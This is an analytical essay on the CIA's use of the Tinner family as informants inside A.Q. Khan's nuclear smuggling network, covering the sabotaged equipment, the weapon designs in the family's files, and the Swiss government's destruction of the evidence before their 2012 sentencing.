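Pumps from one small batch reached two secret enrichment programmes and were damaged in both. Laboratories sell off old equipment, which a dealer might resell to anyone, but that would hardly explain this pattern. In *Operation Sabotage*, a July 2010 article for The New Republic, Eli Lake also reported that David Albright told him the Los Alamos and Oak Ridge laboratories had modified the pumps, and that a senior intelligence official confirmed it. This is unusually good evidence for such a secret operation.

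The power supply, which came from Turkey, did more damage. Iran installed it at its enrichment plant at Natanz, where it failed in early 2006 and destroyed about 50 centrifuges. Iran said that somebody had manipulated the equipment and that it checked all imported instruments afterwards. A later article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center states as fact that the United States diverted and tampered with the power supplies before delivery. Frantz, co-author of *Fallout*, told Fresh Air that the CIA had sabotaged Turkish-made electrical regulators that turned up in both Iran and Libya. He may have meant the same equipment.

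Unlike the pumps, the power supply has not been traced in any published account. In early 2006 Iran's engineers had little experience of running centrifuges, and a fault in an ordinary power supply could have wrecked some. Sabotage is still the likelier explanation because both sides describe it that way, but the engineers' superiors would rather have blamed a foreign enemy than their own staff, and American officials had no reason to refuse the credit.

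### The route to Natanz

The Libyan pumps most probably came through Khan's network, because his suppliers provided nearly everything for Libya's plant.

The Institute for Science and International Security cites a senior official close to the IAEA, who said that one Pfeiffer pump reached Natanz through a Dubai trading company. This is consistent with the Khan network, but Dubai had many trading companies and the institute did not name this one. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had its own purchasing bureaus, as Lake describes. It also used front companies such as Kalaye Electric, which the US Treasury sanctioned for trying to buy centrifuge magnets. Any of these bureaus or companies could have bought a pump in Dubai without Khan or Tahir.

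The official mentioned a single pump at Natanz. If he was right, the other six went to Libya, which never enriched any uranium, or to other sites in Iran. The part of the operation that outsiders can trace was therefore small, and most of it may have targeted Libya's programme, which was already failing on its own.

The Turkish power supply is also plausibly linked to Khan, whose workshops in Turkey, some of them equipped by the Tinners, made products that included power supplies. But when the unit failed, the network had been broken up for two years and Urs and Marco were in custody. Either Iran had bought the unit before the network collapsed and installed it later, or Iran was still buying from a Turkish firm after the collapse. If it was still buying, the Tinners had no part in the delivery, although the CIA could have learned about the firm from them.

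### Whether the Tinners were involved

Frantz told *Fresh Air* that the pumps entered Khan's network through the Tinners, while *Focus* had only raised the possibility. Albright's institute said that it did not know whether the family was involved, and that such claims "require greater scrutiny".

The institute was responding to a mistake in Lake's article, which originally cited Albright as the source for the claim that the Tinners had sold the pumps. The New Republic printed a correction. Albright believed that Iran had received modified pumps, but he did not know who had sold them. Lake's sources for the family's role were The New York Times and others he did not name.

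The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, because Albright did not deny that the Tinners were involved. The CIA would not necessarily have told him, but he had followed the case closely enough that one might expect him to have heard something. He also distrusted the Tinners' accounts of their own work.

The published claims are also not fully independent. Lake relied partly on the Times, and Frantz told Fresh Air that he had drawn on published reports as well as his own sources. The unnamed officials cited in these accounts may be the same few people.

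The story is plausible because Friedrich Tinner was a vacuum engineer, and a customer would not have been surprised to get a pump from him. The CIA could have chosen the Tinners for that reason. But an official who knew only that faulty pumps had entered the network could also have guessed from Friedrich's trade that they came from the Tinners.

The dates fit poorly with the claim that the Tinners passed on the pumps. The laboratories bought the pumps in 2000, when Urs is the only Tinner alleged to have been working for the CIA. If the family became informants in 2003, either the pumps went undelivered for about three years or other people had already delivered them. A Tinner role is more plausible if the CIA recruited Urs early, but nobody has proved that it did.

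The family may also have handled the pumps without knowing they had been sabotaged. One of the CIA's front companies could have sold them to a Tinner company or to a buyer in Dubai. No source says this happened, but it would fit both the officials' statement that the pumps went through the Tinners and the lack of any sign in the Swiss case that the family knew about sabotage.

The 2012 trial did little to settle whether the Tinners had passed on sabotaged equipment. Albright and Rietz report that Friedrich refused to discuss what the CIA had paid for the family's "special works". He could have been hiding a sabotage operation, but the special works he did describe were sales of leftover stock to the Americans, and sabotaged pumps would have had to go from the Americans to the Tinners.

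The Tinners also did not mention sabotage when the judges asked what their cooperation had achieved. They may have promised the CIA to keep quiet, or worried about upsetting the plea bargain, so their silence is only moderate evidence that they had no sabotage to report.

### Urs's account of flawed parts

*Fallout* includes another claim, about the parts made in Malaysia. Frantz said that the CIA had told Urs how to build tiny flaws into the centrifuge components he was making for Libya, and that Urs had described this to Catherine Collins in great detail. Frantz mentioned no other source. At the time, Urs was facing charges for making those components, and he would have looked much better if he had made them badly on purpose.

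Urs Tinner's complaints about poor aluminium tubes in March 2002, which ISIS treats as evidence on when he began working for the CIA, suggest that he was not sabotaging equipment. But a saboteur would also have needed good metal, because poor tubes might have led Tahir to inspect everything else. The complaints also don't show what Urs was doing in the summer of 2003, when the last consignment left Malaysia.

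Flaws would have made no practical difference to Libya, which had no P2 rotors. The United States later removed much of the equipment from Libya and could have checked the sabotage claim against the parts, but it has not published any result.

### How sabotage endangers a source

An intelligence service that wants information from an insider needs the buyer to keep trusting him and placing orders. Sabotage puts that trust at risk each time equipment fails.

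In an earlier American operation, the informant did not deliver the sabotaged equipment. In the early 1980s Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel working for French intelligence, handed over thousands of pages about Line X, the KGB unit that acquired Western technology. According to Lake, the CIA then fed Line X modified equipment, including computer chips and turbines, which American companies had helped to prepare. Vetrov only supplied information about what the Soviets were looking for, so a broken turbine would not have led the KGB straight to him. If the Tinners had delivered the pumps, a faulty one would have led the Libyans or Tahir straight to the family.

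Gus Weiss, the White House official who helped to conceive the operation against Line X, thought it would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they "would be likely to question and reject everything Line X collected". This is a strong argument if the aim is only to slow a programme down. A buyer who learns that one pump is faulty has to examine every pump, and may throw away good ones. Iran said it checked all its imported instruments after the Natanz failure, which suggests that it bore at least some of this burden.

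But the same suspicion falls on everyone who supplied the goods, including any informant. In 2008 Iran hanged an electronics vendor, Ali Ashtari, who had confessed to planting Israeli-supplied viruses and tracking devices in equipment used by senior officers of the Revolutionary Guard. His confession, made in Iranian custody, is poor evidence of what he did, but the case shows the danger a supplier faces if the buyer suspects him.

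Sabotage may also lead buyers to stop importing. A senior official in the Obama administration told Lake that it "forces the Iranians to make machine parts themselves", which he counted as a success because it takes longer. But making parts at home also means fewer foreign orders, invoices and shipments, which the Tinners relied on for their information. An intelligence service then has to find other ways to track the buyer's progress.

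Sabotaged goods have to be real enough to pass the buyer's inspection. The Christian Science Monitor's review of *Fallout* quotes the book's account of an IAEA engineer who did not doubt that the altered pump would fail, but suspected that the Iranians could find and correct the fault. He thought the Americans had taken "a huge risk". Frantz believes that this is what happened. He says the flaws caused some delay, after which Iran had pumps and regulators that it needed. He also sees Stuxnet, the computer worm later used against Natanz, as a sign that the earlier sabotage had not worked. That doesn't quite follow, since a government that wanted only delay might use one method after another. Seven pumps would also have been of little help to a country that could buy others.

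The delay is very hard to measure. In the autumn of 2008 the centrifuges at Natanz produced 90 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month, but by the end of the year the same centrifuges produced only 70. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2010 that they were running at 20 percent efficiency, and could not rule out sabotage as one of the causes. Michael Adler of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, thought that inexperienced scientists or a poor design could explain the low efficiency. These figures date from years after the Tinners' arrest, so they are not a test of anything the family may have delivered.

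### Inspectors and planted faults

International inspectors rely on serial numbers and invoices to trace equipment from a plant back to its manufacturer. This can show them who supplied a secret programme and who else the supplier may have served. They traced the pumps to a laboratory belonging to the United States, one of the IAEA's most powerful member states. They could ask Washington to explain, but it could not have answered honestly without exposing the operation.

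Inspectors who discover sabotaged equipment also face an awkward choice. Telling the inspected country would alert it to the sabotage, but keeping quiet would help conceal an attack on a plant that the country has opened to them, and its government may one day find out. A planted fault can also mislead inspectors about the programme, because machines that keep failing may make the engineers look less capable than they are.

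According to Mian, *Fallout* says that the CIA went further and lied to the IAEA about the network. If that is true, the CIA was withholding information from inspectors about the suppliers whose goods they were trying to trace.

Albright's institute blames the clumsy American intervention in the Swiss case for tipping off Iran to the sabotaged equipment. That may be partly right, but Iran had earlier warnings. *Focus* published its story about the pumps a few weeks or months before the Turkish power supply failed. That failure prompted the checks on imported goods, more than two years before the *Times* report.

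Iran has since used the danger of sabotage as an argument against sanctions. ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges* reports that in January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then a vice president, acknowledged that Israel had hidden explosives in a centrifuge platform bought for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. He said Iranian staff had found them. Iran International adds that he blamed sanctions for leaving Iran and its allies open to such traps, and that it was unclear when the incident had happened. Zarif had a political case to make, but a country that cannot buy openly does have to rely on middlemen it can't easily check. If an inspector asks for the names of those middlemen, a saboteur could use the same information.

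## What the Tinners held back, and the cost of waiting

The CIA could check some of what the Tinners told it. If Urs reported that centrifuge casings had left Malaysia, someone could find the shipment and inspect it. It was much harder to know what the family had left out. Swiss investigators who seized the Tinners' computer files in 2004 found nuclear weapon designs among them.

### The designs in the files

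The files totaled more than 1,000 megabytes and were encrypted, which made them hard to read, Albright wrote in June 2008. The weapon designs in them differed from the set Khan had sold to Libya. The Swiss parliament's Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that the family had received them through Khan's network.

Switzerland has no nuclear weapons experts, so in 2006 it asked the IAEA to look at the designs. The IAEA advised the Swiss to contact the United States or the five recognised nuclear weapon states as a group. A senior IAEA official also told Pakistan. By Albright's account, the Pakistani officials were shocked because they realised the designs must have come from their own arsenal. In public Pakistan denied it. Crail quotes a Foreign Ministry statement that no foreigner had access to the country's designs. Khan called the story a lie when a reporter telephoned him, according to the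 Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?*

Accounts differ on how complete the designs were. A diplomat described them as incomplete "bits and pieces". According to *Fallout*, as reported in International Business Times' *Book accuses US, Swiss of nuclear cover-up*, IAEA investigators identified scanned elements of a Chinese design and possible elements of two Pakistani ones in the material they were allowed to see. The article also mentions more than 300 schematics. These accounts could all be true, since 300 drawings may not make a full set and the investigators saw only part of the files.

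How complete the weapon designs were matters more for estimating the harm than for judging the Tinners, because a CIA officer paying for information about nuclear smugglers would have wanted to hear about even a fragment of a design.

### Whether the CIA knew

According to Albright, the Tinners had apparently not told the CIA about the designs, and their cooperation was partial at best. He gave no source, but the order of events in his account supports him. The American government began asking the Swiss for the files in spring 2006, after the IAEA had told it about the designs. If the Tinners had described them to the CIA in 2003, it is odd that the government waited so long to ask. Albright also wrote that the family had refused to help the Swiss authorities locate the designs.

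The CIA may already have known what the Tinners were holding back. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (2019), which draws on *Fallout* and on interviews with people involved, describes the Jenins break-in of June 2003 in more detail. A second CIA team had arranged to meet Marco at a hotel in Vaduz at the same hour, so the burglars knew he would not come home. The computer files they copied included the weapon plans and the family's correspondence with Khan, and the CIA then used them to press the Tinners to cooperate.

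If that is right, the CIA had the designs about three years before the IAEA saw them. Since the US government would already have had a copy, its later request to the Swiss would have been an attempt to get the plans out of a criminal case.

But the CIA may not have been able to read what it copied. The Christian Science Monitor reported that American intelligence had apparently cracked the family's codes and discovered the second design only in 2007. Yet the Neue Zürcher Zeitung reported that the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, had already told the Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, about the plans in July 2006, and the oversight delegation says the ministry first learned of them that month. Perhaps the Americans had learned from the IAEA what the files contained before they could open them, or perhaps the Monitor had the year wrong.

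The CIA probably had a copy of the designs from June 2003, couldn't read all of it, and heard nothing about them from the Tinners. If it did read them at once, that reflects worse on the agency and no better on the Tinners. The CIA would have known within days of signing the contract that its new informants were hiding the most dangerous thing they had, and would still have left the originals with them until the Swiss arrived.

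A more innocent explanation for the family's silence is that they may not have known everything in their files, because Urs scanned documents for Khan in bulk, though a nuclear weapon design would be hard to overlook. The encryption is weak evidence that they knew what the files contained, because smugglers have reason to encrypt all their business papers. Their refusal to talk after their arrest is not conclusive either, since a defence lawyer might have advised it whatever they knew.

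### How far to believe a paid insider

The CIA must have had few illusions about the family, since the US government had been complaining about Friedrich for more than 20 years by the time the agency was recruiting him. He had left an earlier employer, a Swiss valve company, after the Americans told its head about his close contacts with Khan, and he founded his own firm in 1982.

According to Albright and Rietz, the Tinners admitted in their plea agreement that they had known as early as 1998 or 1999 that they were aiding Libya's nuclear weapons effort. The written judgment is less definite about whether they knew who the customer was, but either way they had four or five years to tell somebody before they signed with the CIA.

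The Tinners weren't much more forthcoming afterwards. When the judges asked what their help had been worth, they would not say. Urs generally resisted questions about his work for the CIA, although an announcement right after the trial said he would publish a book by the end of the following month. He had said more on Swiss television in 2009, where, according to Dawn, he claimed to have sabotaged enrichment equipment so that it would fail on first use, but did not say which country it was for.

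The family was also vague about money. When the judges asked about accounts in Liechtenstein and elsewhere that seemed to hold income from Khan's network and the CIA, the Tinners mostly said they did not know or could not remember. Albright and Rietz raise the possibility that the family had also supplied India's centrifuge programme. If it did, nobody has said whether the CIA heard about it.

An informant like this is most useful on matters that others can soon check and that he loses little by revealing, such as Tahir's orders or the contents of a shipment. He is least reliable about what he has earned, what he knew and what he has kept. The weapon designs would have been particularly hard to get from him because they were incriminating, easy to hide and possibly worth money.

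An informant who doesn't expect to be prosecuted has less to conceal. According to Albright, the CIA promised to help keep the Tinners out of jail, but it misunderstood the Swiss justice system. The prosecutors would not treat the family's work as grounds for immunity unless the CIA showed that the cooperation had been extensive and continuous, and the CIA never did. If the Tinners doubted that the CIA could keep its promise, their doubts were justified and gave them a reason to withhold information.

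Whatever its legality under Swiss law, the break-in makes more sense given that the Tinners were holding material back. It let the agency compare what they had handed over with what they actually had. But it covered only one house and one office, and according to International Business Times's summary of *Fallout*, hard drives belonging to the Tinners turned up in Thailand, Malaysia and South Africa.

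### The argument for waiting

An intelligence service with a source inside a smuggling ring has to decide when to act on his information. Seizing a shipment he reported may expose him, and shutting down the ring ends his reporting. Waiting may reveal other customers and workshops, but the ring keeps shipping goods in the meantime.

Regardless of the Tinners' role, American officials argued for years about whether to stop the Khan network immediately or keep watching until they could dismantle it completely, and those who wanted to wait won. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official who worked on non-proliferation until August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times that "we could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time".

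The officials who thought the intelligence too limited to act on may have disagreed with Einhorn less than it seems. Governments could have raided some companies with partial knowledge, but they would have needed much more to make Pakistan give up a national hero. In January 1999 Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to stop nuclear dealings with North Korea. Sharif replied that there were no such dealings. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier general unrelated to A.Q. Khan, said that the American warnings had been vague and that real evidence would have led to action. He was defending his own government, but Pakistan did respond differently to the evidence that London and Washington had by late 2003.

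The services also waited for reasons largely unrelated to gathering more intelligence. A former intelligence officer said the National Security Agency might have lost a collection system costing millions of dollars if anyone had acted on the information it collected. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and did not want to upset it. Waiting does not make either problem easier. The system would have been just as exposed two years later, so a government that puts protecting its sources first always has a reason to delay.

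Richard Falkenrath, who was on the National Security Council staff in 2001, recalled a suspicion that the intelligence agencies were "all about reporting and watching". Frantz thinks this was an old habit. He told Fresh Air that in 1975 the Dutch security service wanted Khan arrested, but the CIA advised the government to let him go and watch him. Frantz is judging with hindsight, since few people could have guessed in 1975 what Khan would become.

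### What reached Libya from 2000 to 2003

The years 2000 to 2003 are the best test, because there is a fair record of both what the services knew and what Khan's customers received. The table's information on the services' knowledge comes from a British official inquiry and from officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Its information on deliveries comes mainly from the IAEA, the same newspaper and Tahir.

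| Year | What London and Washington knew or decided | What reached Libya |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Khan was supplying a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and his network was moving to mass production | Two sample P2 centrifuges |
| 2001 | The CIA briefed the new Bush administration, which wanted to learn more before acting | Uranium hexafluoride, by Tahir's account; warhead plans, late that year or early in 2002 |
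| 2002 | The network was based in Dubai, produced parts in Malaysia and was central to a Libyan weapons programme | P2 components in bulk from December |
| 2003 | The British judged in January that waiting had become dangerous; the BBC China was stopped in October | More P2 components, and the part of the ship's cargo that searchers missed |

The hardware did little lasting harm. Early in 2004, American, British and IAEA teams arrived in Libya to dismantle about 500 tons of equipment from Khan's network, and an American military aircraft flew the most sensitive items to Tennessee. Nobody could have counted on that outcome in 2001, but even the American analysts' pessimistic forecast put a Libyan bomb a few years away, in 2007.

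The sale of the warhead plans is harder to excuse. The Los Angeles Times calculated that Khan sold them to Libya at least 18 months after American and British intelligence had concluded that he was running a smuggling ring and had identified Libya as a suspected customer. Tenet boasted of this period that "we were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms", but John Wolf, then the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, was unsure whether either government knew about the plans until Libya decided to disarm.

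If the services missed the sale, they didn't choose to let the plans go in exchange for more knowledge, because they didn't know the plans were being sold. Urs, if he was an informant by then, either didn't hear about the sale or didn't report it. He may well not have heard, since Khan negotiated with the Libyans without the Tinners. Anyone who argues for waiting assumes that the services will notice when the goods become more dangerous, and in Libya they may not have.

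### What the delay gained

British intelligence knew far more about the business in January 2003 than in the spring of 2000, which was a real gain. Khan had turned to South Africa and Malaysia as the Pakistani government tightened its control over his laboratory. If the police had raided Dubai in 2000, he might simply have moved again. Wolf called the operation "a textbook case of government doing things right", although he belonged to the administration that ran it.

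George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, saw no gain from waiting. He pointed out that Iran had obtained centrifuge equipment and knowledge and possibly a weapon design, and that nobody knew what North Korea had received. Both objections apply more strongly to the waiting before 2000. Two former officials who read the reports said the CIA had learned about Khan's sales to Iran in 1989. Einhorn said officials thought the Iranian connection had fallen off during the 1990s, but Khan remained Iran's main supplier for at least a decade. A raid on Dubai would have done little to stop his separate dealings with North Korea.

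Atif Amin, a British customs investigator who looked into the network's suppliers in early 2000, was also puzzled by the delay. He thought the United States could have been "more proactive", according to CBS News' *"Fatal Error" Changed Nuclear History*.

The case against waiting is much stronger from the summer of 2002. By then the network had realised it was under surveillance, and its members began shredding papers and deleting emails. One senior investigator told the Los Angeles Times that they "had a long time to destroy evidence". The services were now losing some evidence as well as gathering it. The British did not decide until January 2003 that they had waited too long, and no one stopped a ship until that October. Most of the bulk deliveries of P2 components took place in those 15 months or so.

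The services also failed to eliminate the whole network. Police reached the South African workshop late, and early in 2005 investigators in Europe found signs that parts of the network were buying for Pakistan again. On this record, waiting until the spring of 2002 is defensible, because the services were still finding major parts of the business. The next year and a half of waiting looks more like indecision, unless it produced gains that remain secret.

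The Tinners' share of the blame depends on when the CIA recruited them. If it was 2003, only 15 weeks passed between their contract and the seizure, and Italian authorities caught most of what SCOPE had sent out in that time. The services had still waited since 2000, but they were relying on other sources. If Urs was reporting from 2000, the CIA was paying a man who was equipping workshops for the Libyan order. Albright wrote that the available evidence did not support the view that Urs gave substantial, continuing help in those years. The worst case for the agency would be that it recruited Urs early and he reported little, because it would have tolerated his work for Khan without learning much from it.

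### Drawings that nobody can recall

Libyan officials handed over Khan's warhead plans in two plastic shopping bags, and the people who took them away could count the pages. With electronic files, investigators do not know how many copies exist or who has them.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said publicly in November 2005 that the network had copied at least one weapon design onto a CD-ROM "that went somewhere that we haven't seen", according to The New York Sun's *Pakistan Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Bomb Designs*. Crail adds that the design in the Tinners' files reportedly also turned up on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities. Even if copies reached Iran or North Korea, a stolen design is less useful to a state than a working enrichment plant, because the nuclear material for a bomb is harder to obtain.

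Simon & Schuster's summary of *Fallout* calls the American claim to have dismantled the network a case of "too little, too late", partly because such designs had already got out. A CIA spokesman, George Little, denied that the agency had bungled its handling of Khan. Whether waiting let the designs spread depends on when the network copied them, and no public account gives a date. If Khan's people had spread them before the spring of 2000, closing the network that year would not have recovered them. But Friedrich digitised his plant diagram as late as December 2000, so the network was still digitising its documents while the services were watching, and three more years gave it more time to pass the files on.

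An intelligence service can let several shipments of valves and casings through and stop the important one, or recover the equipment later, as the Americans did in Libya. But it has to intercept drawings before anyone copies them, which is usually when it knows least. It might do so if an informant warns it that the files exist. Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, said in June 2008 that fear of the network sharing weapons technology was one of the reasons for closing it down. Swiss investigators had already found the designs by then.

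The Tinners were among the few people who could have told the CIA who else had copies of the designs. A senior IAEA official told Albright in 2008 that others were bound to have received them, and wondered how anyone could recover the designs without knowing who those people were. In 2012, after the trial, Albright and Rietz wrote that the American and Swiss governments would need to keep monitoring the family, partly because of a suspicion that it still had centrifuge and weapon designs.

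## What protecting the informants cost in Switzerland

The CIA promised to help keep the Tinners out of jail, but Swiss prosecutors had never agreed to that. After the first arrest in 2004, the American and Swiss governments spent about five years trying to keep the family's work for the agency, and if possible the family itself, out of court. All three Tinners were still convicted. By then the Swiss government had destroyed most of the evidence and quarrelled openly with its own judges, who never found out what the family had done for the CIA.

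### Arrests and requests for help

Swiss officials started looking into the family early in 2004, after news of Khan's network first came out. According to Albright and Rietz, the Bush administration tried to prevent an investigation by vouching for the Tinners in private meetings. The attempt failed because the Swiss kept finding evidence of crimes.

That October German police arrested Urs on suspicion of breaking the German weapons law and of treason, and in May 2005 Germany extradited him to Switzerland. The Swiss detained Friedrich and Marco that September. Over three years investigators searched the homes of the Tinners and people close to them, and many companies, and seized laptops, business papers, phones and passports. According to the Bundesstrafgericht, the Swiss sent 22 requests for legal assistance to 17 countries between December 2004 and October 2007. Some produced documents,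 computer data and witnesses. The United States did not help, although it was best placed to say what the Tinners had told the CIA and how much they had earned.

The connection with the CIA may have kept the sons in custody longer. Albright and Rietz write that the courts denied Urs and Marco bail because they might flee the country, perhaps with the agency's help. Urs spent more than four years in custody before any trial, and Marco more than three. Gotthard Lerch, the German engineer responsible for the South African part of the Libyan order, was sentenced to five and a half years and served two. Tahir, whom Malaysia held for four years without charge, was the only other member of the network locked up for about as long as the brothers.

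### No trial for spying

Swiss law forbids people to act for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, or to spy there for one foreign state against another. Both offences could have applied to the Tinners and the CIA officers who ran them. Because these are political offences, prosecutors need the government's approval to pursue them. The prosecutors asked for it in April and October 2006.

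In March 2007 the prosecutors also asked the federal investigating magistrate to open the judicial examination that such a case then required before trial. He declined to start until the Federal Council had answered the two requests. It refused both on 29 August 2007, which protected the American officers as well as the family.

The parliamentary committees did not dispute that the government had the power to do this. The decision removed some charges but left all the evidence in place. Switzerland therefore had a lawful way to keep CIA officers from being tried, and had used it 11 weeks before ordering any files destroyed.

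The refusal did not affect the main charge of helping to make nuclear weapons, which prosecutors could pursue without permission. A trial on that charge would have exposed the operation, because the Tinners' best argument for leniency was that they had become CIA informants.

### What Washington wanted

On 12 November 2007 the justice minister, Christoph Blocher, told his colleagues that Washington was pressing Switzerland to hand over the data in the Tinner files or completely destroy the sensitive information. But the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that the Americans had also suggested a milder option. Switzerland could place the weapon designs in the care of a recognised nuclear weapon state, and Swiss authorities would still have access to them for the prosecution.

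This suggests that Washington preferred having the designs kept safely to having them destroyed. The offer is also odd, because the US government wanted no trial. Perhaps the officials who worried about bomb designs could accept a prosecution, while those who worried about the CIA could not. The designs contained nothing about the agency, whose dealings with the family were in other papers.

The CIA had its own reasons to fear a trial. Albright and Rietz write that a full trial would probably have revealed more of its secret activities, some of them allegedly illegal under Swiss neutrality law. Hans Hirter, in a chronicle of Swiss politics, records the allegation that the CIA had demanded the destruction of the files to protect its informants.

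The CIA probably had future informants in mind too. Anyone considering a similar offer would have noticed if men who had worked for the agency went to prison after it had promised to help them. This is an inference from the CIA's interests, but it would explain why a series of senior American officials took up the case of three Swiss engineers who were no longer useful.

Fear of nuclear proliferation explains why Washington wanted the bomb designs destroyed, but not why the Swiss also destroyed the family's bookkeeping, which looks like evidence for the secrecy motive. The Swiss government's explanation was that nobody had separated the dangerous papers from the rest in time. If that is true, so much was destroyed more because of Swiss disorganisation than because of American demands.

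The sources also differ on how long the pressure lasted. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Der Atomwaffen-Krimi von Bundesbern* (2019) describes the government as being under massive American pressure from 2006 to 2013. Albright and Rietz, writing in 2012, thought it had stopped years earlier.

### The order to destroy everything

On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council ordered the police to destroy everything they had seized from the family, including all copies, by the end of the year. The IAEA was to supervise the destruction. Albright and Rietz put the seized material at about 500 gigabytes, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

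The justice ministry warned the ministers in its proposal that the order would deprive the case of most of its evidence and that prosecutors would probably have to close it. The ministry argued that the danger of the material and Switzerland's treaty obligations and foreign relations outweighed the interest in a proper trial.

On 31 January 2008 the prosecutors again asked the magistrate to open his investigation, and he did so on 7 March. When he then asked the federal criminal police to help him find copies of the destroyed papers, the head of the Federal Office of Police forbade it. The new justice minister, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, and the Federal Council backed the ban. The ban is hard to justify on security grounds, because proving that Marco had sold valves did not require bomb designs.

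The oversight delegation, which was entitled to see secret government papers, learned of the order only when it approached the ministry in February 2008. It recommended destroying only the papers that were a problem under international law, but it had not understood that the rest would be destroyed that same month. The public found out in May. Widmer-Schlumpf said at the time that the actual investigation files still existed, according to Hirter. The police destroyed the last of the seized papers on 6 June 2008. The trial judges later found that the government had completely removed the files documenting the family's work with the Americans.

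### Whether the order was lawful

Two articles of the Swiss constitution let the government issue emergency orders, one to counter serious threats to internal or external security and the other to protect the country's interests abroad. Under either article, a measure must be necessary, urgent, proportionate and justified by an overriding public interest. The delegation tested the order against both articles.

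It rejected the security argument mainly because of the timing. The justice ministry had known about the designs since July 2006, but the government took another 16 months to seriously consider how dangerous they were. By then there was no specific threat, and the government could have stored the designs more securely. It had not asked its own intelligence services to help assess the risk.

The delegation also found no overriding foreign-policy interest. The ministers never named a specific consequence abroad that only destroying the evidence could prevent. On whether the destruction was proportionate, the delegation noted that the Federal Council never discussed the American proposal, which would have preserved the courts' access to the material. Officials could also have sorted the material and destroyed only the designs.

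The delegation criticized the ministers' handling of the case as much as the decision itself. In its view, the justice ministry had briefed the government late and one problem at a time, and the other ministers had never asked for a full account. This may be why they never considered the milder proposal.

The government had some good reasons for destroying the bomb designs. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire them, so having the designs in police hands was an embarrassment and possibly a breach. The IAEA did not want them, and handing them to the United States would have meant giving evidence to a country whose officers were suspects. The ministry later said that it preferred to destroy the plans partly to preserve Swiss sovereignty, and that millions of people could die if the plans fell into the wrong hands.

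In June 2009 the Federal Council replied that the delegation's own findings showed the government had acted lawfully. It agreed that governments should use emergency powers sparingly. According to Hirter, it rejected the criticism that it lacked a proper plan for handling secret business that cut across ministries. In the Conseil fédéral's *Affaire Tinner*, the French text of the reply, the government noted that the ministry had been informing the delegation directly of secret decisions in the case since early 2009, and called this an exception that set no precedent.

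The treaty argument is strong for the weapon designs but weak for everything else the police had seized. In 2009 the Swiss asked the IAEA about enrichment papers, which are sensitive but are not bomb designs, and the agency replied that international law did not forbid Switzerland to have them.

### The copy in the archive

The government soon had to make the decision again, on a smaller scale. In the spring of 2006, before anyone in the ministry knew about the designs, the federal police had photocopied their final report and its 39 folders of attachments to save the prosecutors the work. The prosecutors were short of space, so they put the copy in their archive, and everyone forgot about it. On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case found it.

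The find forced ministers to drop part of their earlier reasoning. In February 2009 they decided that most of the copy could go to the court after all, because it was small enough to sort. An IAEA expert sorted it in three days in March. The head of the Federal Office of Justice then forbade the prosecutors to tell the magistrate that the papers existed. The magistrate learned of them on 1 April, at the same time as the public. By 7 May he had 24 of the 39 folders.

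The government had been waiting for the IAEA to tell it which papers Switzerland could keep. The answer came on 10 June, and the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen reproduce its main points:

- A state without nuclear weapons should not in principle possess weapon documents, but it matters why it has them, and a criminal prosecution is a relevant reason.
- Only people who need the documents should see them.
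- Once the prosecution is over, nothing justifies further access, and destruction is then the safest course.

This came close to the delegation's reading of the treaty. On 24 June the government decided to destroy the weapon designs, which filled 103 pages, or 58 without duplicates, and to replace them with sheets describing what had been on each page. In its public statement the ministry quoted the IAEA's remark that destruction was safest, but the IAEA had been talking about destruction after a trial.

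The magistrate, the accused and their lawyers could read the enrichment papers and take handwritten notes, but not copy them. The delegation called this absurd. Swiss export law controls such documents only when they cross the border, so a private citizen could lawfully keep the papers at home, while the government would not let a judge put them in his file.

The sharpest dispute was over Folder 10, the only folder that dealt with the Americans. It held information about the Tinners' cooperation with the American services. On 2 July the delegation received a correction to the June decision that added this folder to the papers to be destroyed. The ministry refused to give the delegation a copy, and the delegation's vice-president had trouble even getting to read it. Under a further correction, the government would not destroy the folder but would withhold it from the court, so it was still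 trying to keep the CIA's role out of the trial. The Federal Chancellery attributed the episode to a drafting mistake. That is possible, but the delegation wondered whether American intelligence had played a part in the new destruction order.

The magistrate now tried to take the papers by force. The Federal Council refused to hand them over, and the Bundesstrafgericht treated its letter of refusal as a possible appeal. On 8 July the court ruled that the magistrate could use coercion if necessary, with the papers under seal. He arrived at the federal police offices the next day with Bern cantonal police. They found none of the disputed files but took a safe that he thought contained the keys to them.

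A week later an IAEA expert told the delegation's president that the 103 pages did not contain everything needed to build a weapon. The government then put off destroying them, and in early August the magistrate was able to read the enrichment papers. Widmer-Schlumpf still refused to give the court the original weapon designs. In September the delegation told the government that the government alone was responsible for the designs and for destroying them too soon.

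The copy restored only part of what the prosecutors had lost, but it helped show that the 2007 order could never have worked as intended. Other copies had reached the courts through appeals over the sons' detention and other matters. Albright and Rietz point out that the Swiss had also shared evidence with many governments and foreign advisers, none of whom had to obey the Federal Council.

### The plea bargain

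The magistrate finished in December 2010 and recommended charges. Friedrich began plea bargain talks, and in November 2011 the prosecutors agreed to an abbreviated procedure under Swiss law, in which the accused admits the facts and both sides agree on a sentence. The judges can accept the deal or send the case to an ordinary trial. The prosecutors also dropped a money laundering charge.

On 25 September 2012 the judges accepted these sentences:

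| | Prison sentence | Time already spent in custody | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich | 24 months, suspended | About 5 months | 780 daily rates of 90 francs |
| Marco | 41 months | About 41 months | 259 or 359 daily rates of 30 francs |
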